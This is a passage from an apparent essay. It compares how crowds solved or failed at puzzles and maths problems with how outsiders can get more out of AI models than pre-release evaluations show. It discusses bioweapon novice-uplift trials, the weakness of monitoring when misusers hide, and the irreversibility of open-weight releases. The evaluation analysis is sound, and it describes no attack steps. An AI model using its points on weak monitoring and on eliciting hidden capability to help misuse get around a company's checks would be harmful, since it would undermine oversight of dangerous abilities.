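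Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, were two of the first. They started with a free version of ChatGPT and problems chosen at random, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. An AI researcher later gave them subscriptions to a stronger version. They noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to word their prompts to make problems seem easier than they were.

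Price also worked out a procedure in which he asked a chatbot for a solution, then asked a new chat, without the context of the first, to check it. He repeated this until the solution seemed correct. AI companies had been building harnesses that automate much the same loop, but Price did it by hand with only a subscription.

As in The Beast, the person who took the first step often needed someone else for the next. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto announced a solution to Problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in 1977. In January, he and Price found a solution to Problem 728 with GPT-5.2 Pro. Barreto checked the logic with Aristotle, an AI tool from the start-up Harmonic, and a software engineer on the forum had ChatGPT write up the result. Price has said he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, so Barreto helps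 him find mathematicians who can.

Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates using public models produced most of the new results, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several start-ups were working on the same problems, in some cases with stronger internal models. For a few months, outsiders may have been getting more out of weaker models than companies did out of stronger ones. That changed in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a far more important problem than most of those the amateurs had solved.

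The contribution of the amateurs' methods is hard to measure because the amateurs had many problems to choose from and the easy ones were solved first. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reports that AI tools had helped with around 100 Erdős problems by February, at first by finding solutions that already existed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the best-known list of AI results on these problems mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones. The list also doesn't give the number of problems attempted, so it can't be used to work out how often attempts failed.

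Even figures from companies need careful reading. A team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 problems marked as open and reported 13 results, but nine of those were old solutions that people had forgotten. A success rate of 13 in 700 would therefore overstate how many problems the AI had solved itself. It might also understate the success rate on problems that really were open, since nobody had checked the database labels one by one.

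Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, ran a more controlled test. Bloom chose 65 open problems for their difficulty and interest, and the researchers expressed them as 68 conjectures in Lean. They gave five models one attempt at each conjecture with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none.

They then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different agent settings, and it settled three more. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original test.

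A larger budget seems to have mattered more than repeated attempts. Astra settled the first conjecture in all six attempts and the second in all four. Each solution to the other three cost more than $300, and the cheapest cost $363. A test with the original limit would have recorded these solutions as failures, and repeating it would have helped only if a later attempt had happened to cost less.

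One of the three was found by accident. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the researchers had estimated its spending from an older model's prices, which were about half as high. A run that should have stopped at $300 therefore continued to $405 and produced a disproof of Erdős's oldest open problem. Adamczewski and Bloom left that disproof out of the benchmark score. Most of the remaining 63 conjectures received two to five full attempts, all unsuccessful.

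### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service.

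The 372 results are 9% of the problems attempted. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which would be about 6% of all attempted. They very roughly estimate the cost of an average result at $100 to $1,000. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

The release suggests that powerful models now need much less guidance than they did at the start of the year. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept unpublished. The rules barred human help, but OpenAI's staff guided the model by hand in what The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* calls a "chaotic sprint". OpenAI judged that at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct, and changed its mind about a sixth.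 It later published prompts meant to imitate its staff's guidance, and said it could now tackle such problems with a simple prompting strategy. Eight months after the sprint, a single prompt was enough for most of 372 results.

Price's experience is similar. In December 2025 he and Barreto had to disguise how hard a problem was. The following spring, he gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of Problem 1196, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The model found an approach that nobody had applied to the problem in 60 years. This was one of many problems he tried, so it doesn't prove that wording had stopped mattering.

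The phrase "a single prompt" may also leave out a lot of work, because an agent can run for hours, check its own arguments and start again, as h1 does. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026), a critic of the AI industry, complained that OpenAI had not explained its procedure or its failure rate. The number of problems attempted gives a rough failure rate, but his complaint about the procedure is fair, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. The company may have built into its agent the kind of checking that Price did by hand.

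Outsiders didn't have the model, so they couldn't try a new prompt or a better harness on the roughly 3,600 remaining problems. The release therefore can't show how much more they would have gotten from it. There are signs that extra effort would have helped with some of those problems. OpenAI had earlier spent millions of dollars on computing for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics, using the same model and as many as 10,000 agents. One of the most important October results, which ruled out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a region near the edge of the critical strip, also didn't come from the standard procedure. But OpenAI hasn't said whether a single prompt would have failed on those two problems.

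The 9% figure depends on which problems OpenAI chose, so it isn't a general success rate for single prompts. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes a test of several GPT models on 200 conjectures picked at random from a large collection. The models proposed proofs or counterexamples for 125 of them over three rounds, in which later rounds could build on earlier failures. A language model accepted 84% of these, or just over half of the 200 conjectures, but no experts checked them. That rate is several times OpenAI's, even though the models were probably weaker, so the random conjectures must have been much easier on average.

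### Whether the gap is shrinking

The table lists the comparisons above in which people got more out of a model, or out of models from about the same time, than an earlier test had shown.

| Test | Date of later result | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 2024 | 40% | 92% |
| CyberSecEval 2, two categories | 2024 | 5% and 24% | 100% and 76% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 2025 | 8% | 32% |
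| ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 31% | 54% |
| PutnamBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2026 | 54.5% (sample of 200) | 89.0% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 3% | 7% |

These figures are too different to show a trend. Some of the later results cost far more than the earlier ones, and researchers publish large gains more readily than small ones. The gap on any single benchmark must also shrink eventually, because a model that scores 95% on its first test leaves only five points to add. A gap as large as the 52 points on InterCode-CTF can still recur on a harder benchmark.

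There is better evidence that elaborate harnesses are losing their advantage. The creators of a system called Numina-Lean-Agent had used a team of specialised agents, a hint from a second company's model and a budget of $1,000 on the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam competition. Moalla and colleagues solved it with GPT-5.2 alone in h1 for about $82. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an earlier experiment on open conjectures about number sequences, in which helper agents, a permanent memory and a library of mathematics papers did not change a basic agent's accuracy. They included these features anyway, in case future models could make better use of them. So far, the evidence points against Goemans and colleagues' suggestion that elaborate harnesses might help more as models improve. But it comes almost entirely from mathematics, where a model can use a proof checker to find mistakes at every step.

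Simple features still matter a great deal. Moalla and colleagues compared two plain harnesses on the Putnam problems. Both let the model edit a proof and try again, but an efficient connection to Lean was enough to reverse the ranking of two leading models. With Claude Opus 4.5, h1 solved seven of the 12 problems from the 2025 competition, while Numina's system, built on Claude Code, had solved four with the same model when it had no help from others.

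The size of the gap therefore depends on what the first test included. Claude Code let Palisade match a harness that had taken 500 hours to build, because Anthropic had already done most of the work. An evaluator who starts with a good current agent will leave less for outsiders to find than the first testers of InterCode-CTF did. But outsiders will have a larger combined budget, and some will be willing to spend much more than $300 on one problem.

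People can also remove obstacles unrelated to a model's ability, such as CAPTCHAs. Kapoor and colleagues point out that evaluators can do this by hand during a single long task, but not when running hundreds of tasks. A user with one goal can do it every time. More capable models may need fewer clever prompts, but Palisade's agents would have missed most of the Cyber Apocalypse challenges with any model, because their harness could not connect to the machines involved.

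## When more people do not help

Much of the evidence so far comes from puzzles that people solved and models that improved with extra effort. But some puzzles went unsolved for years despite large, determined crowds, and some organisers expected their solvers to be much faster than they were. People using a model can also get worse answers than the model gives on its own.

### Puzzles that resisted crowds

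The makers of Perplex City sold 256 puzzle cards and meant the hardest to be almost impossible. Card 256, "Billion to One", came out in 2006 and showed a photograph of a man beside the Japanese words for "find me". A hint line gave his name as Satoshi. Players had to find him, anywhere in the world, and get a password from him. That November, a player called Laura Hall started a website, Find Satoshi, where searchers pooled what they knew. One player soon identified the town behind him as Kaysersberg, in Alsace. National newspapers and television covered the search, but it still took 14 years.

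The designers had expected players to reach Satoshi through friends of friends, much as Weisman had imagined the players of The Beast reaching experts. Satoshi was a friend of someone at a public relations agency, probably in Los Angeles, that worked with the game's makers. Early on, somebody emailed Hall a tip pointing to Los Angeles but didn't reply to her questions. When she tried again a couple of years later, the person had lost touch with the acquaintance who knew Satoshi. The search may have come within two people of Satoshi and stopped because of one unanswered email.

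A chain of acquaintances works only if everyone in it passes the question on. If each of six people has a 30% chance of doing so, the whole chain works about once in 1,400 attempts. The MIT balloon team paid everyone in its chains, while Satoshi's searchers could appeal only to people's curiosity. Satoshi had agreed not to come forward, and he forgot the game within about a year.

In December 2020 a Reddit user, Tom-Lucas Säger, put the photograph into PimEyes, a face-recognition search engine. It found a picture of a man holding a beer, posted online in 2018. Hall emailed the man and had her answer a day later. Säger had used a new tool to solve a puzzle that thousands of people had failed to solve without it, though the same search would have missed that picture before 2018. Earlier in 2020, Hon had written in *What ARGs Can Teach Us About QAnon* that some people had thought the puzzle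 would be easy but he had been less convinced.

Card 238 was harder still, because it required a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Many players assumed that this was a disguise for some easier puzzle, and their forum thread about it ran to 697 posts. One newcomer, cthrag yaska, wrote in *Silver #238 Riemann* about thinking through the card alone for a weekend, then reading the thread and finding much the same ideas near its beginning. The game's makers finally told a player, in an email reproduced in Perplex City Wiki's *Riemann*, that they did want a proof and that somebody might find one someday.

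Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude on November 20, 2026, in 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers. The game's website had closed long before, so nobody can enter the answer. More players would not have helped with this card, since mathematicians had already been trying for a century and a half, and the proof came only when the best solver improved.

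The designers knew that the Riemann card was out of reach, so it doesn't count as a forecasting error. What the makers of the *Liber Primus* expected is less clear. Cicada 3301, an anonymous group, posted three sets of puzzles between 2012 and 2014 to recruit "intelligent individuals", as Toohey (2026) recounts in *An anonymous group posted internet puzzles to recruit code-breakers, then vanished*. The third set included the *Liber Primus*, a book written in runes. Discovery UK's *Cicada 3301* reports that solvers have deciphered only 19 of its 75 pages. The rest still had no translation in December 2026, according to Qué!'s *El misterio de Cicada 3301 sigue sin resolver 14 años después* (2026).

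These solvers were organised. Taiiwo, Artorias and colleagues, in *Cracking Cicada 3301*, a talk by leaders of the main solving community, described nine years of work and the struggle to stay motivated. But much of the crowd's effort may have gone into methods that could not succeed. Some of the solved pages use a cipher that turns each of the 29 runes into a number and adds a key to it, starting again from zero after 28. If *p* is the message and *k* the key, two neighbouring runes in the coded text come out the same exactly when

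*p*ᵢ₊₁ − *p*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ − *k*ᵢ₊₁ (counting in a circle of 29)

The left side is the step from one letter of the message to the next. In English text converted to these runes, even the rarest step occurs 1.82% of the time, according to artwaste.land's *One Bit of Structure*. A cipher of this kind should therefore produce at least about 236 repeated runes in the 12,955 neighbouring pairs on the unsolved pages, but there are only 86. Unless the message isn't in ordinary English, or its author chose the key to avoid repeats, no additive key will decrypt the pages, and ten thousand more people trying such keys would not help, however independently they worked.

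Solvers of another puzzle, in the video game *Noita*, have ruled out more. The game contains nine messages made of eye-shaped symbols. *The Eye Messages*, by Unsolved Puzzles, lists them as unsolved and says the developers have confirmed that they contain a real message. Players took the game's code apart to make sure nothing in the game reacts to the eyes. They also found a reading order that turns the symbols into the numbers from 0 to 82 with no gaps, and showed that simple substitution can't explain the messages. The favourite theory is a cipher that works like a deck of 83 cards, reshuffled after every letter. According to jasper-r's *Noita eye Message bubble shooter*, experienced cryptographers have tried for years without reading a word.

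Both puzzles give solvers very little sign that they are getting closer to the answer. Suppose a puzzle has five parts with 100 possible answers each. If solvers can check each part separately, they need at most 500 guesses. If they learn only whether all five are right together, they may need 100⁵, or ten billion. A crowd of 7,000, each making 100 guesses a day, would solve the first version in minutes but might spend 39 years on the second. The Beast's puzzles were mostly of the first kind, because each solved clue opened a page or got a reply. With a strong cipher, a nearly correct key can produce text that looks as random as the text from a completely wrong one.

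Sometimes everyone is trying the wrong approach, and one solver who tries a different one is enough. In August 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 worked alone for 44 minutes on the Cyphral Distich, two lines of 32 numbers each in a book from 1653, and arrived at a solution. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, explains that earlier solvers had tried the standard attacks on ciphers, while the model noticed that the book also contained 32 numbered petitions. When Schneier (2026) mentioned the result in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, a reader replied with a link to a claimed refutation. People can keep disagreeing about whether such an answer is right, because the cipher has only 64 numbers and its author died centuries ago.

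### Hunts that ran too long

Every January, teams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spend a weekend on the MIT Mystery Hunt, a series of puzzles that leads to a hidden coin. The team that finds the coin has to write the next year's hunt. Organisers want somebody to win on time, so they have to forecast how fast strong teams will solve the puzzles. Unlike the designers of The Beast, who underestimated their players, they have sometimes badly overestimated the teams.

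The 2013 hunt lasted 73 hours and 18 minutes, the longest up to then, according to The Tech (2013), MIT's student newspaper. Its organisers, a team called the Manic Sages, had not meant it to run into Monday. A member of the winning team, in *On entitlement and the Mystery Hunt* (2013), blamed puzzles with too few clues and organisers who misjudged the difficulty. The 2023 hunt, run by a team called teammate, also ran into Monday. puzzles.wiki's *MIT Mystery Hunt 2023* gives a start at 1 p.m. on Friday and a winner at 7:23 a.m. on Monday, more than 66 hours later. The organisers gave out free answers so that other teams could get further. In 2025 a team won at 11:47 on Sunday morning, which Irpan (2025), who has helped write several hunts, called a reasonable time.

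More than 6,000 people took part in the 2023 hunt, and ARGNet, a news site about these games, reports that several teams had over 100 players working on the puzzles. But the players were split among more than 300 competing teams, averaging about 20 people each. When one team solved a puzzle, the others still had to solve it themselves, whereas in The Beast one player's solution moved everyone forward.

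A difference in skill between the people who test a hunt and the people who play it might explain the overruns. The organisers are last year's winners, so they are unusually good at puzzles and may mistake their own pace for a normal one, which would make the hunt too long. The designers of The Beast were a small team who had never met players like theirs, and if they were worse at puzzles than those players, they would have made the game too short.

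The 2017 hunt is an exception. The previous year's winners wrote that one too, but it ran short. Irpan (2017) recalls that some of his teammates arrived on Saturday morning to find only two puzzles left. He had contributed to the 2013 hunt, and he concluded that "time estimation is hard."

His part in 2013 complicates the explanation further. In *A Prelude to the Inevitable Long Post About MIT Mystery Hunt 2023* (Irpan, 2023), he describes testing a puzzle called Infinite Cryptogram when he was 17. It took him nine hours over a week. He told the organisers that it seemed long, but supposed that a "real programmer" would need far less time. By allowing for the difference between himself and the real solvers, he made a potentially useful warning easier to dismiss. Another puzzle from that year, 50/50, hid its information in the odds of a simulated coin. According to Khovanova, in *The Most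 Difficult Hunt Puzzle*, testers couldn't get through all four of its layers, so the organisers removed one.

The testers seem not to have been the main problem in 2023. Teammate normally required two clean test solves of every puzzle. Chen, who had also helped write the 2021 hunt, says in *Mystery Hunt 2023* that the testing looked basically the same to him both times. Most of the puzzles he saw seemed defensible individually, but they were too hard on average. Nobody tested more than a fraction of them, so nobody experienced the whole hunt. The organisers also settled the order of the opening rounds late, and one of Chen's puzzles ended up in the first round, to his horror.

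Suppose a hunt has 150 equally long puzzles, and the organisers' estimate for each is typically off by 50%. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel out, and the total will typically be off by only about 4% (50% divided by the square root of 150). But if the organisers also underestimate every puzzle by 30%, the total will be 30% too low, no matter how many puzzles there are. Irpan calls what happened in 2023 a "systematic underestimation of difficulty and length", and notes that the organisers had planned an easy opening, a medium second part and very hard final rounds, but each came out a step harder.

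The difference between testers and solvers matters, but it doesn't by itself determine the direction of the error. Test conditions matter too, because testers see one puzzle at a time, while a team on Sunday night has dozens open and is short of sleep. The two clean solves may also mislead the organisers. If only one group in three can solve a puzzle, they will need about six groups to get two successes, and if they then look only at the successes, the puzzle will seem no harder than one that every group can solve.

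The organisers of the 2022 hunt had tried to test nearly all of it together, and devjoe, who worked on it, recalls replacing a few puzzles that seemed too long or problematic. Chen thinks a complete test would usually take more hours than a team can get from people who haven't already seen the puzzles.

Team size is also a poor guide to success. Irpan (2026) describes joining a new team of 32 strong solvers that year. He thought they had a chance of finishing but didn't really expect to, and they did. Large numbers help most with puzzles that split into small, independent pieces. One 2023 puzzle, Terminal, consisted of 62 word-guessing games that a team could share out. ARGNet gives the example of a puzzle that would take 50 people a fun half hour but one person a tedious 25 hours. The total is 25 hours of work in both cases, assuming nobody has to wait for anyone else.

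### Patterns that nobody put there

A crowd looking for hidden messages will also find some that don't exist. The Cloudmakers knew this, so Hon and the other moderators required "SPEC" in the subject line of any speculative message. Members could post as much speculation as they liked, and others could skip it. Some of it turned out to be true. Hon argues that without such a rule, speculation takes over because it is easier and more fun than research, and people start treating a guess as fact when they see it repeated often enough.

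People have twice connected Hon's puzzles to other mysteries. The man on the card shares the name Satoshi with bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, so people regularly wrote to ask whether he had created bitcoin. Then, in June 2011, Hon's company made a puzzle about cicadas for a BBC series on mathematics. Cicada 3301 appeared six months later, and some people decided that Hon was behind it. He told an interviewer that it was "a big coincidence", but not everyone believed him.

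Hon mainly compares alternate reality games with QAnon, the far-right conspiracy theory whose followers piece together cryptic posts by an anonymous "Q". He does not think that QAnon is an alternate reality game, but it offers some of the same pleasures, such as doing research, connecting clues and being admired by other followers. Game designers have to end their stories and pay their staff, so players' wrong theories cost them money. Q had no deadline, and followers who misread a message just made more material for one another. No answer could count as the right one, so followers had no way to find out that they were wrong.

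The games were somewhat less strict than this suggests. Designers sometimes changed the story to fit the players' mistakes. A writer for Lonelygirl15, an online drama with hundreds of thousands of followers, recalls that a crew member once accidentally walked into the background of a shot, and viewers decided that the heroine was in danger. When a character later turned out to be working for the villains, the viewers cited the shot as proof that they had seen it coming. Designers also joined the forums under false names to plant clues and even give out solutions. The players' record therefore includes some successes that the designers helped along or created afterwards, which would not happen in research on a bacterium or a bank's software, because nobody would change either one to fit a popular theory.

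Outside games, the same habits can hurt people. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, users of a Reddit forum tried to identify the bombers from public photographs, and Hon treats the forum as the standard example of online detective work gone wrong. He also corrects a popular story about his own group, the Cloudmakers. A few members did suggest "solving" the September 11, 2001 attacks, but the moderators and most members quickly stopped them.

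Puzzles usually have an answer that somebody can check. A wrong password doesn't open the page, and *I Love Bees* players settled weeks of argument about the coordinates by seeing whether the payphones rang. Players can also make their own checks. The *Noita* players keep a list of nine observations that any proposed solution must explain, so they can reject most theories without knowing the true one. But a check only stops a crowd from believing wrong answers, and does not help it find the right one. Two Mystery Hunts ran into Monday even though the organisers tell teams at once whether an answer is correct.

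### People who do worse than the model

The comparison with AI models is hardest to reconcile with experiments in which people had a capable model and used it poorly. In the best known, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems from ten scenarios written by doctors. The participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they liked, such as a search engine.

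| | Names a relevant condition | Chooses the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The participants who used models did no better than those who didn't, partly because they often left out important symptoms. The models also tended to offer several possibilities, and participants didn't know enough to choose among them. When the researchers had another model play the patient, the results did not predict how badly real people would do.

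This resembles the tests in which AI agents had to pool private clues. A model working alone read the whole scenario, but in the experiment it had to get the symptoms from the user. That made the symptoms harder to learn, and the user added no medical knowledge. The models are all long out of date, and a newer one might ask better questions, but it would still depend on the user's answers.

An older survey, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), points the same way. It combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did worst at making decisions and better at creating things such as text or images. They tended to help when the people were better than the system and to hurt when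 the system was better, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong moments. Most of the systems in these experiments were far simpler than a current model, so the survey is now mainly of historical interest.

Two trials published in 2026 are closer to what evaluators worry about. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices biology problems relevant to biological weapons, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Unlike the medical participants, these novices gained a great deal from the models, but they too did not use all of the models' ability.

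In the other trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic code. Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group with the internet alone. The model group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

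Novices therefore got very different results on written problems and in laboratory work. A model can explain how to keep cells alive, but somebody has to notice that a dish looks wrong and have steady enough hands to fix it. Ten thousand users can't divide that hands-on skill among themselves the way players divided up the knowledge of Kannada and Morse code.

### When the games are a good guide

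The puzzles that crowds finished in hours had parts people could work on separately and answers they could check quickly and easily. People also badly wanted to succeed, and nothing physical held them up for long. Even the balloon contest and the payphone missions, which took place outdoors, only required somebody to be nearby.

Looking for flaws in widely used software closely resembles solving the puzzles in these games. Attackers can divide up the code, test an attack on a copy to see whether it works, and make enough money to be strongly motivated. Proving theorems in Lean is also similar, although a long proof may not be divisible. Making a biological weapon is a poor match at the laboratory stage, where the work is physical and the feedback slow. The planning stage may be a better match, though a novice would still struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one. Medical advice to the public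 is a poor match mainly because patients who need a model's help usually can't reliably recognise the right diagnosis.

These conditions also help explain the cases where more people did not help. Solvers of the *Liber Primus* were motivated and faced no physical obstacle, but they had no way to confirm part of an answer. Players of "Billion to One" could check the final answer perfectly but nothing before it, and they depended on strangers who had no reason to reply. The Mystery Hunt met all the conditions fairly well, but it overran when its organisers wrote too much hard material.

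Average results, including those from the Oxford experiment, are a poor reason for reassurance about a dangerous ability. If the question is what people can possibly do with a model, the best user matters and the typical one hardly does, as with the teams in DARPA's contest. A user in the Oxford experiment who had copied the whole scenario into the chat would have scored close to the 94.9% that the models managed alone, so the low scores don't show the limit of what people could do with the models.

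The objection holds for tasks such as finding a flaw in software, where one success is enough. It is less convincing where users can't recognise their successes. In the medical experiment, about a third of the users named a relevant condition, so at least one in a hundred was nearly certain to be right, but that person had no way of knowing it. The best user's result also needs to be compared with what they could have done without the model. In the laboratory trial, five people finished with only the internet, so the fact that four finished with a model doesn't show that the model made the task possible.

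A trial of that size can't rule out an exceptional user either. If one novice in 2,000 could do something remarkable with a model, a group of 77 would have about a 96% chance of including none. A large population of users would include many, but the people with the patience and skill to get the most from a model would probably also get furthest without it.

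## How to correct the forecast

After The Beast, game designers made changes that mostly limited the damage from a wrong forecast rather than making their forecasts more accurate. AI evaluators can copy some of these changes, though a company cannot always take back what it has released.

### What designers changed

McGonigal estimates that about 60% of the content of I Love Bees existed when the game launched. The designers had planned some of the rest and left much of it open.

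After the payphones rang, the designers published more than 100 new puzzles and worked in as many as possible of the methods players had tried without success on the 210 coordinates, such as Morse code and anagrams. They also drew on the players' ideas for the missions. When some players brought musical instruments to the payphones, McGonigal and her colleagues asked them to improvise songs over the phone with musicians elsewhere in the country.

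Writing a game week by week meant the designers had to predict what familiar players would do within the next week, instead of what strangers would do in three months. They could still get that wrong, as they did with the relay mission. The method also needs a team on call for months and someone to keep watching the players. McGonigal tracked 47 forums but stopped after ten weeks, when there were more than a million posts and the discussion had become too scattered to follow.

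Other designers released clues on a schedule, which limits how fast players can progress, however clever they are. Rusty Quill's *The Magnus Protocol ARG* (2023) describes a game the company ran to accompany a podcast. One clue was on a telephone line. Until September 22, callers heard a voicemail message pointing to that date. At midnight the designers replaced it with a voice reading coded numbers, and a few days later with white noise.

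Restricting a clue to a certain time of day can delay a group much less than a lone player. Another clue in the same game appeared on a website only at 3 a.m. in the visitor's time zone. A lone player might have had to wait nearly a day, but it becomes 3 a.m. somewhere about once an hour, so a worldwide group had to wait about an hour at most.

Designers also have to keep players away from unreleased material. In 2011 Valve promoted *Portal 2* with puzzles hidden in other studios' games, in instalments dated April 1, 7 and 12. Jagnow (2011) recounts in *The POrTAl TwO ARG* that a few players broke into the system that sent unfinished versions to developers and got later material early. Valve removed the material, and some studios hurriedly improved their security. One developer had put alarms in his game to detect tampering, and players set off every one. Cheating was still rare by Valve's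 count, which traced only 1.3% of the game's rewards to one published method of bypassing the security, but one person who gets in early can tell everyone else.

Designers also made tasks that needed many people. MasterNewMedia's *Alternate Reality Games*, a reprint of part of a 2006 white paper by a game developers' association, reports that designers of large games admitted making many puzzles too broad for any one player. ARGNet describes a puzzle that required players to coordinate pressing 35 keys on a chat server. In the *Portal 2* game, one studio gave the tools for solving some easy puzzles only to certain players, selected by a calculation on their account numbers, so the others had to find them. Jagnow reports that such puzzles were relatively easy to make, took some time to solve and were popular.

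These tasks stop lone players, and even a group needs time to find the right people. But these tasks would slow someone with AI agents much less, because a person who needs 35 helpers can start 35 copies of a model. According to the white paper, fans usually pooled their answers even in games meant for one player, and latecomers could read a complete solution.

O'Reilly's *Challenging the Audience to Act*, a chapter of Andrea Phillips's guide for designers, suggests using challenges as a "throttle for content". But one level of difficulty rarely suits everyone. Electronic Arts hoped its 2001 game *Majestic* would appeal to both casual and serious players. Universe Creation 101's *Tier Types* reports that newcomers had trouble with the puzzles while experienced players found them too easy. Electronic Arts gave serious players a harder side story to keep them occupied without letting them get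 ahead in the main one.

*Majestic* also shows how badly a company can misjudge how many people will take part. About 800,000 people began to register for the free first instalment, 71,200 finished, and only 10,000 to 15,000 paid to continue. A forecast of paying players based on the initial interest would have been more than 50 times too high.

After two decades of alternate reality games, designers were still misjudging their players. Rusty Quill's team was convinced that players would find a certain blog within 24 hours, but the players took far longer and then doubted that the blog was part of the game. They also struggled with Morse code hidden in a video. Because the game was live, the team could put the same code on the blog.

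### A forecast that was nearly right

Valve had run a smaller game in March 2010 to announce *Portal 2*. Jagnow writes that the puzzles were challenging but that players finished the whole sequence in only a few hours. This sounds like what happened with The Beast, except that the designer had expected players to be this fast. In *Alternate Reality Game puzzle design*, Foster (2013) says he estimated that the initial puzzles would take seven hours, and players took seven hours and 16 minutes.

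Foster controlled the pace with one slow step. Players found radios in the original *Portal* that played strange signals, and decoded the signals into pictures. The pictures contained pieces of an MD5 hash, a 32-character fingerprint that is easy to calculate from a text but impractical to reverse. The text was a telephone number, so players had to calculate the fingerprint of one possible number after another until they found a match. The number connected them to an old computer in Foster's kitchen, which sent pictures from the new game through a 1987 modem.

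Foster compares the search to a slow reaction in the Sun that sets the rate of everything after it. He wrote a program to try the search himself, so he could check this step instead of guessing. Suppose the search takes six hours and the other steps together take one. If the designer is wrong by a factor of two about the other steps, the estimate of the total is off by an hour at most.

Such a step does not hold back every crowd. A ten-digit number has at most ten billion possibilities, so a computer that checks 400,000 a second needs about seven hours to try them all. A hundred such computers could split the list and finish in about four minutes. Foster made his forecast partly because he expected very few people, perhaps only one, to attempt the search. The forecast is also only one success, and he may have been lucky.

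The equivalent for evaluators is the bottleneck test, which is reliable only if nobody can avoid the bottleneck. Some of Foster's players skipped the radios by extracting the sound files from the game's data, but they found no way around the hash. An evaluator who relies on novices' lack of laboratory skill should likewise ask whether those novices could hire someone who has it.

### What a company can take back

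A designer whose players finish early can write more puzzles next week. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also respond, by adding safeguards, closing accounts or withdrawing the model. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can copy them and run the model privately. The company cannot recall the copies or see how people use them, and any harness invented later will work on them too.

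A forecast for an open release has to hold for as long as copies of the model exist, while a forecast for a hosted model has to hold only until the company next checks. A hosted model can still cause permanent harm before then, because an attack that somebody has already written with it will still exist after the company withdraws the model.

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a small group before everyone else, so that some of the surprises come while it can still respond. This exposes the model to many users who learn from each other, which a laboratory test can hardly reproduce. However, it delays the full release, and a small group may not include anyone who would find a given problem. If one user in 10,000 could get something dangerous out of a model, a random group of 1,000 would have less than a 10% chance of including one. The company would need about 30,000 users for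 a 95% chance.

Early users are not a random sample, which can make them more or less useful for correcting the forecast. In the *Portal 2* game, the people who organised the players' information joined as soon as they recognised what it was, while the studios' own fans took longer to get interested. Early users of a model may also be unusually keen and skilful. But if the company picks trusted customers as its early users, they are unlikely to try what a criminal would.

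Monitoring has a similar weakness, because people who misuse a model have good reason to hide it, whereas game players discussed nearly everything in public. A company must also be able to act on what it sees. McGonigal recalls a team game in San Francisco in 2002 whose welcome message jokingly told players to drop their pants and dance. Most of them took this for their first mission and did it. The designers were watching from among the people in the park, but they had agreed to stay out of sight and had no way to intervene. A company can avoid this by deciding beforehand which findings will delay the next stage and who has the authority to delay it.

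### Testing for the best case

A company also needs better tests before the release. Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations, which are meant to find the best an agent can do rather than its average performance, so an evaluator can spend the whole budget on one serious attempt.

They describe such evaluations by five features, none strictly required. The agent works with real services and people, on a task that would take a person days or weeks. There are only a few tasks. People may help the agent with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and the researchers read the records of what the agent did, not just its score.

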